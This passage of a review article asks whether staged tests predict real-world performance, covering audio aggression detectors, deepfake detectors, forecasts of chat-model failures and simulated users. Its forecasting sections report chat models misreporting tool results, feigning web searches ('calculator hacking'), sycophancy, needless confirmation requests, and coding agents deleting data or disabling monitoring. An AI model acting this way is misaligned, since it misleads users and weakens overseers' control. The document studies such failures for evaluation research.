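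In *Methodology*, Kao and Gillum describe installing the device in two American high schools and recording students playing games such as Pictionary. In about two hours without any real or simulated aggression, the software raised 565 false alarms, or almost five a minute. Excited screams and shouts caused 402 of them, loud discussion 75, laughter 43 and cheering 42.

In a separate test, pairs of students tried to scream aggressively. The software responded to 30 of the 65 screams that annotators considered convincing (46%). It also responded to 34% of the screams and shouts that annotators considered non-aggressive and to 30% of laughs, which were spontaneous. An alarm was therefore little help to staff in judging whether anyone was in danger.

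The false alarms are better evidence than the missed screams, because the students at play were really excited, whereas the screams were acted. Kao and Gillum acknowledge that actual victims might scream in a way that the software recognizes more easily. They also warn that the false alarm rate during a noisy game doesn't represent an ordinary school day. They had no comparable score from the manufacturer, so the test can't be used to measure how far the device's performance had fallen since its development.

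The device may have given false alarms because it tended to respond to high, rough voices, and laughter, coughing and cheering often share those qualities. Some very high shrieks didn't trigger it. Sound Intelligence suggested that the device might not process the highest frequencies, or that the shrieks resembled babies' cries the company had labeled non-aggressive in the training data. Quiet anger didn't trigger the alarm either, so the software would have missed a threat in a calm voice.

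Buyers have reported both false alarms and missed detections. *Audio Surveillance Systems at Schools Appear To Confuse Laughter With Aggressive Behavior* mentions alarms set off by slamming locker doors and by students loudly wishing their friends a happy birthday. *Listening for Trouble* (2019) reports that a New Jersey hospital stopped using the system after a trial in which it failed to detect a seriously agitated patient. These are anecdotes, but the hospital's experience shows that the missed screams were not due only to bad acting.

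### Fake voices that express emotion

Speech deepfake detectors try to distinguish recordings of people from synthesized or altered speech. Researchers usually report a detector's equal error rate, which is the percentage of fakes it misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same percentage of genuine recordings. Guessing gives 50%. This measure somewhat overstates how well a detector would work in use, because researchers choose the threshold using the test recordings, whereas a bank using the detector has to choose one in advance.

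Mahapatra, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AffectDF*, tested detectors on emotional fakes made in 14 ways, with various programs and source recordings. The table compares these results with the detectors' scores on two older, mostly neutral test sets, ASVspoof2019 and ASVspoof5. Each detector appears twice, once trained on each older set.

| Detector | Trained and tested on ASVspoof2019 | Same version on AffectDF | Trained and tested on ASVspoof5 | Same version on AffectDF |
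|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLSR-Mamba | 0.20% | 29.78% | 7.27% | 35.27% |
| ProSDD | 0.42% | 31.04% | 7.38% | 12.49% |
| XLSR-SLS | 0.56% | 44.91% | 39.62% | 32.28% |
| AASIST | 0.83% | 56.40% | 25.77% | 18.00% |
| RawNet2 | 4.60% | 59.71% | 43.61% | 33.02% |

XLSR-Mamba's error rate rises from 0.20% to 29.78%, which would make the detector useless for many purposes. If one in every thousand calls to a bank were fake, about one alarm in three would be correct at an error rate of 0.20%, compared with about one in 425 at 29.78%.

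But Mahapatra and colleagues made all the fakes themselves, so the table compares one staged test with another. It doesn't give an error rate for fakes used by criminals, who may choose different software, send the sound over a bad phone line or keep only their best attempt. The ASVspoof5 scores also weren't always too optimistic, since three of the detectors trained on that dataset did better on the emotional fakes.

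For a more direct test of the effect of acting, the researchers used the same three programs to make fakes from acted speech in the Emotional Speech Dataset and from spontaneous speech in MSP-Podcast. Of the 20 combinations of detector and training method, 12 had a lower overall error rate on the spontaneous versions and eight had a higher one.

Some error rates differed greatly between acted and spontaneous speech, but in opposite directions. Among detectors trained on ASVspoof2019, ProSDD's error rate on fakes from the program StyleTTS2 was 18.5% with acted speech and 54.2% with spontaneous speech. XLSR-Mamba's error rate on fakes from another program, F5-TTS, was 53.7% with acted speech and 25.6% with spontaneous speech. Each set had only four speakers, and the two collections also differ in ways unrelated to acting, so these figures don't isolate the effect of acting.

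### Where a staged score was a good guide

The detectors often relied on a cue that indicated the target more reliably in the developers' recordings than elsewhere. An actor reading a fixed sentence can show anger only by changing the voice, and a volunteer falling onto a mattress doesn't try to avoid the fall. A program that makes fake speech may leave traces that other programs don't. A detector can score well on such recordings without learning what anger, falls or fake speech are like in general. Scores on staged recordings should therefore predict performance in use best when the cue is equally reliable there. Testers can check this by looking at a few natural cases and the detector's mistakes on them.

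In the deepfake tests, detectors' rankings carried over better than their error rates. The five detectors trained on ASVspoof2019 ranked in the same order on AffectDF as on the older test, but with far higher error rates. A buyer who chose among them using the older test would have picked the best one for AffectDF but badly underestimated its error rate.

The ranking was less reliable for the versions trained on ASVspoof5. Four of the five detectors kept their order, but XLSR-Mamba fell from first to last. It had led ProSDD by only 0.11 percentage points on the older test, but its error rate on AffectDF was about three times ProSDD's. If two detectors score nearly the same on staged recordings, a small set of recordings from real use would be a much better basis for choosing between them.

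## Do staged prompts predict how often chat models fail in use?

Developers often test chat models on difficult prompts, which produce far more failures than ordinary use. The most direct study of the problem suggests that choosing prompts for their difficulty makes it harder to predict how a new model will fail in use. It provides little evidence on whether inventing prompts has the same effect.

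### How test prompts differ from ordinary ones

Kaur measured how closely test prompts resemble what people type by comparing two standard sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of people's conversations with chat models. One measure of similarity compared words and gave more weight to rare ones. The other compared meanings, using a neural network that turns each sentence into a list of numbers.

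The test prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to each other and 0.057 to the real queries by the first measure, and 0.19 and 0.055 by the second. By both measures, they were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries.

Some of this gap must come from the variety of real queries, since a request for a recipe has little in common with a request for computer code. A figure for how similar real queries are to one another would make the comparison more informative. Kaur also measured the distance between whole sets of prompts. AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020), so by these measures their distance from real queries isn't unusually large.

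Kaur adds the more important caveat that the real queries represent ordinary use, not attacks. A set of harmful requests should differ from ordinary traffic, such as requests for recipes, but it could still be close to what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing test sets. In any case, similarity can't show whether failure rates carry over. Testing that requires making predictions before a release and comparing them with what happens afterwards.

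### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI made this comparison for several versions of ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that replays the openings of real conversations to an unreleased model and grades its next reply. It has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
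2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix the instructions that a grading model will use for each kind of misbehavior, and count how often it occurs in the replies. This rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

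The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concern what the model writes, such as hateful text, help with violent crime or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing the results of a web search or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of three earlier models. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for people who are more careful about privacy or who use ChatGPT at work.

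For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

### Whether failures become more or less common

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with "challenging prompts", a test that OpenAI already used. If a new model fails on more of these prompts than its predecessor, the test predicts that the same kind of failure will become more common in use. The test covers nine kinds of disallowed content, which makes 27 predictions over three releases.

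In 13 of the 27 cases, the rate in use rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these and the challenging prompts in 7. Only 4 of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, so most of this result is retrospective. Across all 27 cases, including those with little change, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

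The two methods were both right in seven cases and both wrong in one, so the gap of 12 to seven comes from the other five. Three of those five concern extremist content. None of the models gave an unsafe reply to the challenging prompts on extremism, so the test predicted no change each time. In use, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, then fell to 0.8 and rose to 4.6. The other two concern help with violent crime.

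If the methods were equally good and the cases independent, one or the other would win all five disagreements by chance about one time in 16. Three results for the same kind of content are not really independent, so the evidence is weaker than that. It favors the simulation but isn't conclusive.

### Difficult prompts are not necessarily invented ones

The challenging prompts are also real; OpenAI collected them from users' conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues therefore compared a random sample of real prompts with a selection of difficult real ones. Their result is evidence about the effect of selecting difficult prompts, not the effect of writing prompts for a test.

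Selection overrepresents difficult cases in the test. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the challenging prompts about hate, but in use the grader flagged only 39 replies in 100,000 as hateful, a rate almost 150 times lower. The test was also misleading about which failures were most common. GPT-5.4 failed more often on the challenging prompts about violence (16.9%) than on those about sexual content (6.7%), but in use disallowed sexual content was eight times as common as disallowed violence. OpenAI warns in its system card for GPT-5.6 that error rates on these prompts do not represent average traffic.

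Building a test from past failures can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose an old model and a new one each fail on one prompt in a hundred, but on different prompts. On a test made from the old model's failures, the old model would fail every time and the new one almost never, although they are equally safe in use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this problem for a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. Other models wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the earlier models to do worse on them.

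Test results on real prompts can also be misleading if the grading is wrong. GPT-5.5 gave safe replies to 86.8% of the challenging prompts about hate, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that requests to translate offensive text had caused the low score, and that translating such text didn't break its rules.

Despite these problems, difficult prompts can help predict failure rates in use if developers first calibrate them against real data. For each kind of content, Williams and colleagues compared three earlier models' test scores with their failure rates in use, then used that relationship to forecast GPT-5.4's failure rate from its test score. The simulation's forecast was better for six of the nine kinds of content, and the forecast from test scores was better for the other three.

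For harassment, the converted score predicted 47.6 cases per 100,000 replies and the simulation predicted 36.5, while the real rate was 63.4. For nonviolent crime, the converted score was much too low. GPT-5.4 passed every challenging prompt on that subject, so the converted score predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, while the real rate was 11.4.

The simulation's overall advantage over the converted scores was statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the converted scores after seeing the outcomes. That correction and their correction of a mistyped failure rate for GPT-5.2 both made their own method look less impressive.

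### Assuming that nothing changes

A developer can also forecast a new model's failure rates by assuming they will equal the previous model's. This takes almost no effort, and for GPT-5.4 it worked about as well as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally accurate, the simulation would do at least this well by chance about two times in three.

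The table gives some of the simulation's best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
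| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the large rise in false reports about tools, which could not have been predicted from the old rate. It also predicted that made-up facts would become less than half as common, but they became slightly more common.

Williams and colleagues emphasize the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change for eight of these, and for only three of the other nine. Large changes matter most to a developer deciding whether to release a model. But focusing on them favors the simulation, because it leaves only the cases in which assuming no change was a poor forecast, and nobody knows before a release which cases those will be.

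The same problem affects the study's most impressive figure, a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates over three releases, measured on a logarithmic scale. Some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others, so even a crude forecast can produce a high correlation. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation with the real rates is about 0.88 for the simulation's predictions and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. Both were typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

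A developer has no old rate to use for a new product or a new kind of failure. The simulation may be more useful there, but the only evidence is one case. When Williams and colleagues applied their automated search to a simulated release of GPT-5.1, the search found a new behavior they call "calculator hacking", in which the model used the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They already knew about this behavior, and it was fairly common, so the search might still miss something rarer.

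### A 21-fold error with real prompts

The simulation's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. It also predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, when the rate actually rose. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

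To find the cause, the researchers separated two sources of error. Requests to GPT-5.4 may have differed from requests to GPT-5.2, which roughly corresponds to wrong shares in the formula for the failure rate in use. GPT-5.4 may also have behaved differently in the simulation than in the product, which would produce wrong rates. They measured the second effect by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations to it and comparing the results with its real replies.

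Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had reproduced the product perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference in the software used to run the model, which they have since fixed. So a test can give the wrong result even when every user message in it is real. The company with the advice line could replay recordings of real callers to a new assistant and still get misleading results if the test version couldn't look up the callers' records.

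This is a bigger problem for models that act on a user's behalf, because one coding task can involve hundreds of commands that read or change files. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another language model to simulate the commands' results, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff.

They then showed a language model judge a real session and a simulated version of it, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time when the model that invented the results could consult the original session, a copy of the code and examples of earlier results. Guessing would give 50%.

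Convincing a judge is a weak test of realism, as the re-enacted radio interviews showed. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often when the researchers replayed its own coding sessions as it had in the originals, which is a better sign of realism. Even so, the method regenerates only the model's next turn, so it can't show how a user would have responded or where the conversation would have gone. Williams and colleagues say that in early experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts.

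### Later forecasts

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts but has reported few checks on them. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 system card that it couldn't fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with the failure rates in use, because it had changed the simulation too much since then.

The company did report how well the new simulation reproduced GPT-5.5's behavior in that model's own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. These figures don't account for changes in what users ask after a release, so they are probably lower than the errors of a true forecast.

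One forecast did agree with later observations. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting stored data without permission or disabling monitoring systems, more often than GPT-5.5 when OpenAI's staff used it for coding. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real use by its staff. But some of the conversations in the simulation came from staff who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this forecast was easier to make than one for a model that nobody had used.

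For the newer GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks and flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This predicts that serious misbehavior will be about half as common with Astra as with Sol, a forecast that also needs to be checked against real use. Outside researchers can't easily do this because OpenAI's conversations are private.

### What old public conversations can predict

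Researchers without access to private conversations could replay public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested this approach with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll, who work on the same OpenAI project, had five newer models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of its conversations, then compared the failure rates in these replies with the same models' failure rates in real use.

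The forecasts were informative but rough. Across 19 kinds of misbehavior, 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For the three models Williams and colleagues examined, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better on a particular kind of misbehavior, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

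WildChat is a useful comparison because its conversations are natural, but they don't represent how people use ChatGPT now. In about two-thirds of the sampled conversations, the user sent at most two messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. People who agree to publish their conversations may also avoid sensitive subjects.

The largest errors were for six kinds of misbehavior that are most relevant when a model uses tools or carries out tasks, such as lying about tool results. Sheahan and Carroll report that these errors were about 37 times as large as those for the other kinds. But they also report an average error of only 3.6-fold for a group of eight kinds that includes all six, so a few extreme misses may account for much of the difference. Either way, short conversations from 2023 contain few situations in which a model could misuse a tool.

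Outside testers also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which can reveal an intention to deceive. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for those eight kinds of misbehavior only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

### A synthetic audit that gave almost the same ranking

Sheahan and Carroll also found some of the best evidence in favor of invented conversations. They compared a ranking of models based on WildChat with one based on Petri, a tool from the AI company Anthropic. Petri generates whole conversations, in which nobody is pursuing a purpose of their own, to provoke serious misbehavior such as deception or resistance to human oversight.

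For the WildChat ranking, Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 prompts. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a fixed list of what to look for. They took the Petri scores from another researcher's published chart and had to work out some of the model names from release dates.

Eleven models appeared in both the ranking based on invented conversations and the one based on real conversations. The rank correlation was 0.97, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models were in the same order. A developer who only wanted to know which of these models behaved better overall could have used the invented conversations and reached almost the same conclusion.

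Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for why the WildChat and Petri results agree, but don't know which is right. WildChat may measure a general tendency towards safe behavior that also determines how models act in the more serious situations that Petri creates. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on common faults, such as making things up, following instructions badly or agreeing to requests that the model should refuse. The two tests would then agree because both measure ordinary quality, and neither would reveal much about rare and serious misbehavior.

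Release dates may also explain part of the agreement. If newer models tend to do better on both tests, the rankings will agree even if neither test can distinguish models of the same age. Comparing models released at about the same time would help rule this out.

The judge was an OpenAI model, so it could have favored the company's models. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the test with a different judge, o3, and the order hardly changed. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so both judges could have the same bias.

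Most importantly, neither ranking measures failures in current use. WildChat put 96% of model pairs in the same order as Petri, but predicted which model would do better in real use only 63.9% of the time. The second task was harder because it involved particular kinds of misbehavior in three closely related models, whereas the comparison with Petri covered 11 models from several companies. Still, the agreement with Petri supports using invented conversations to compare models overall, but not to estimate how often any of them will fail.

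### When real users did not reveal the failure

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

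The model had generally done well on the prepared tests of its behavior. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its safety tests focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, so they were not designed to find a model that was too agreeable in ordinary conversation.

Artificial prompts alone don't explain this, because OpenAI had also tried the update on a small number of real users. The company recorded how they used it, which replies they preferred and whether they gave a thumbs up or down. These users seemed to like the new model. People often enjoy agreement, so a measure of what they like can make sycophancy look like an improvement. OpenAI had also added users' ratings to the model's training, which it believes probably made the sycophancy worse.

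The only warning before the release came from a staged test, in which OpenAI's expert testers talk to each new model. Some of them said this one felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because real users had responded well, and later said that was the wrong decision.

Replaying real conversations might not have prevented the mistake either. The replies would probably have contained plenty of flattery, but OpenAI would have noticed only if a grader had been looking for it or the search for new misbehavior had found it. After withdrawing the update, the company said it would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to its testers' impressions, even when the numbers looked good.

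## Can simulated users and role-players stand in for real people?

Replaying real conversations can't show how users would respond to a new model, so tests of whole conversations need a stand-in for the user. This is usually a language model, called a simulated user, or a person who follows instructions. Both tend to make a system look more successful than it would be with real users, but the error depends on the task and the user, and sometimes they make the system look less successful.

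### Medical knowledge that people could not use

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote the ten descriptions and agreed on the right care, and four others listed the relevant conditions. Three groups each consulted one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

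The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with simulated patients:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients consulting the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People consulting the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who consulted a model chose the right care no more often than the fourth group did, and they were worse at naming conditions.

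The models sometimes didn't mention conditions they could identify because people left out symptoms. They mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that the first message was incomplete in 16, and that the user added symptoms later in only seven of those. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but only one mentioned that the headache had started suddenly. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to rest in a dark room.

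People also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of them were relevant. Of the conditions that people then listed in their answers, 38.7% were relevant, so they were hardly better than the models at picking out the right ones.

Bean and colleagues simulated patients by telling GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, use plain language and not invent symptoms. It had ten conversations with each model about each scenario, 300 in all. As the table shows, the simulated patients reproduced roughly half of the drop in naming conditions and none of the drop in choosing care.

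The simulation was even less useful for finding the scenarios that cause trouble. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right care either every time or never. Yet people using GPT-4o were only about 33 percentage points more accurate on a scenario that simulated patients always got right than on one they always got wrong. The gaps for the other two models were 31 and 20 points. For naming conditions, simulated patients' scores were unrelated to people's. These estimates are rough because they rest on ten scenarios per model, but they give a developer little reason to trust simulated patients to find the dangerous cases.

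The simulated patients probably varied so little because the same model played all of them with the same instructions. Ten conversations with GPT-4o are more like ten visits from one patient than one visit each from ten. Telling a model it has no medical knowledge also doesn't remove that knowledge, so it may still mention the symptoms a doctor would want to hear about.

### Polite customers who give their order number

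*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer service tasks. The tasks come from τ-bench, a standard test in which an AI agent helps a customer change a flight or return an order while following company policy. A language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues had people play the customer instead and kept the same agent, GPT-5.2.

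They scored how closely each simulator resembled real people, from 0 to 100, by averaging six measures. Four cover the conversation itself, namely style, how the customer gives information, requests for clarification and reactions to errors. The other two compare the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings of the agent. To score each feature of the conversation, they doubled the lower of the simulator's rate and people's rate, then divided by the sum of the two. For example, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people in 15.3% of theirs, so its score for politeness was 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48 out of 100.

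The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other.

Simulated customers were more cooperative than people and more similar to one another. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. A simulator would often give a name, email address and order number at once, while a person might only ask for help with a return. Simulators also underplayed frustration, unlike actors, who often exaggerate emotions. People got annoyed and complained, while simulators tended to politely suggest another approach.

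The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded less often with four simulators specially trained to imitate people than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those simulators followed the task instructions badly. One simulator sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

A simulator can predict success rates fairly well without sounding human. GPT-4o scored 31.5 for style, compared with 87.4 for people. But when Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o and with people differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best overall likeness score but was off by 11.9 points. These errors are too close together to rank the simulators confidently, but a tester who wants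 to predict failures should check how closely success rates with a simulator match those with people, as well as how human the simulator sounds.

Making simulators more lifelike also takes more than describing real customers to them. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a new prompt based on their findings, some of its behavior became more human, but its likeness score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Its average error in predicting success rates rose from 18 to 29 percentage points.

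Some errors in the test remain even when people replace the simulator. τ-bench counts a task as a success only if the company's final database exactly matches the expected state. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the test marked as failures.

### Errors in both directions

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) also ran part of τ-bench with people, and found that simulated customers could make the agent look either better or worse than real ones did. They had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times on each retail task. They then chose three tasks for each number of successes, from zero to five, and gave them to participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

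With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with the simulated customer. On tasks it had completed in three of five simulated attempts (60%), it succeeded only 39.0% of the time.

The first of these errors may be partly a statistical artifact. An agent that succeeds on a task one time in five will fail all five attempts about a third of the time, so some tasks that looked impossible probably weren't. This explanation doesn't work for the second error, because a task with a true success rate of 60% is about as likely to look too hard as too easy.

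These results are compatible with the overall inflation that Zhou and colleagues found, because the mix of tasks determines whether tests with a simulated customer overestimate or underestimate success overall. If a test contained equal numbers of tasks from the two groups above, the success rate would be 30% with the simulated customer and 34.9% with people. If only a tenth of the tasks came from the hardest group, the rates would be 54% and 38.2%.

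The error also varied with the participants' dialect. The table compares white speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The last column gives the difference between the agent's success rates with people and with the simulated customer, averaged across the six difficulty levels.

| American participants | Agent's success rate | Average error of the simulation |
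|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |

The agent's success rate with the simulated customer averaged 50% because of how Seshadri and colleagues chose the tasks. This nearly matched its rate with speakers of Standard American English, but only because the simulation's errors on easy and hard tasks canceled out. The simulated results did not show that the agent's success rate would be 11 percentage points lower with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference between dialects remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI, although the oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers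 had only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and could be due to chance.

The choice of simulator also affects the score, so two developers could report different results for the same product. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real people. They found the agent alone at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of those with people, where the customer was more often at fault. A developer who studied only the simulated failures might improve the agent's accuracy without helping it deal with confused customers.

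### Role-players and real callers

The people in all three studies were also playing a part. Bean and colleagues' participants imagined having the symptoms they read about, and the customers in the other two studies had no real flight to change or order to return. The studies therefore compare synthesized users with acted ones, and real users may differ from both. A paid participant has the details of the task on the screen and loses nothing if the agent gets it wrong.

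In *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) gave 39 students three tasks to complete by calling an automated telephone line for Pittsburgh bus times, then compared their calls with 200 from the public. The students got a result in 80.7% of their calls and the public in 67%, even though one of the students' tasks was especially difficult because it involved changing buses.

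The students took more turns and used more words per turn. Real callers interrupted more, asked for help more often and were more likely to press keys instead of speaking. They tended to start with a bus number, while students often started with the place they were leaving from. Ai and colleagues suggest that the students were more patient and tried harder. But the students called on a landline from a quiet room, so their behavior may not explain the whole gap.

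Tests with role-players can also rank systems in the wrong order. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* (Black, Burger and colleagues, 2011) tested competing systems for the same bus line, first with speech researchers who followed scenarios and then with the public. The table covers the three systems that took part in both tests.

| System | Tasks completed, researchers | Tasks completed, public | Word errors, researchers | Word errors, public |
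|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 27.5% | 35.7% |

System 3 was 15 points ahead of System 4 with researchers and 7 points behind it with the public. Each gap is about two and a half times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain either one. System 4 always asked for one piece of information at a time, and Black and colleagues think this made real callers easier to understand. The researchers may have needed less guidance.

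Speech recognition has improved a lot since then, but customers still interrupt, lose patience and hang up. If real customers are harder to help than role-players, even the 63.6% success rate that Zhou and colleagues measured with people overstates how often real customers would be helped. In medicine, role-players could instead make a system look worse than it is, because a patient in pain might describe it more fully than someone who has only read about it.

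### Simulated users compared with real chats

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with the people in 1,000 real conversations from two public collections, rather than with role-players. They summarized what each person had wanted from the chatbot, such as a résumé or advice about diabetes, and had seven simulated users pursue the same goals.

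The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while simulated users based on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 and Gemma 3 wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also tended to reveal more about their lives, express more joy and praise the chatbot more. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 made less than a third as many language errors as real users, while one version of GPT-5.2 made slightly more. Some of the extra praise may have been deserved, because the simulated users were talking to GPT-4o-mini and the real ones had mostly used older chatbots.

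*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, a 2026 comparison, found similar results for the flow of a conversation. Real users needed 34 words for each part of their task, 40% fewer than any simulator. They revealed 56% of the task in their first message, while models that were only prompted to act as users revealed much more and then repeated themselves. Most models trained specifically for the role strayed off task instead, with between 18.6% and 50.5% of their turns unrelated to it, compared with 6.9% for real users.

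Students and patients who leave out important details when they talk to a chatbot are hard to simulate with current methods, and their conversations are also the most likely to go wrong.

### Users in distress

Developers have good reason to simulate people in crisis, since it would be unethical to let an untested chatbot talk to someone who is suicidal. But it is hard to get a model to hide distress on request. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated conversations between chatbots and simulated users with different levels of suicide risk. Their ratings of the risk level usually matched the simulated user's instructions, but their ratings of how openly the user disclosed that risk matched exactly less than half the time.

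This matters for a case like the advice line, where the assistant fails mostly on callers who hide their distress. If a simulated caller who is supposed to hide suicidal thoughts mentions them anyway, the test counts an easy call as a hard one.

Researchers often check simulated users against the instructions they were given instead of against real people. For *Lost in Delusion* (2026), two researchers with doctoral training in clinical psychology rated the distress and delusional content of single messages to see whether the ratings matched the intended labels. Such ratings can confirm that a message sounds distressed to a clinician, but not that a distressed person would send it. Clinicians' experience with patients may also mislead them about how people write to chatbots. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes a test of mental health chatbots, warns that therapy transcripts are a poor standard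 of realism because people are usually much more direct with a chatbot than with a therapist.

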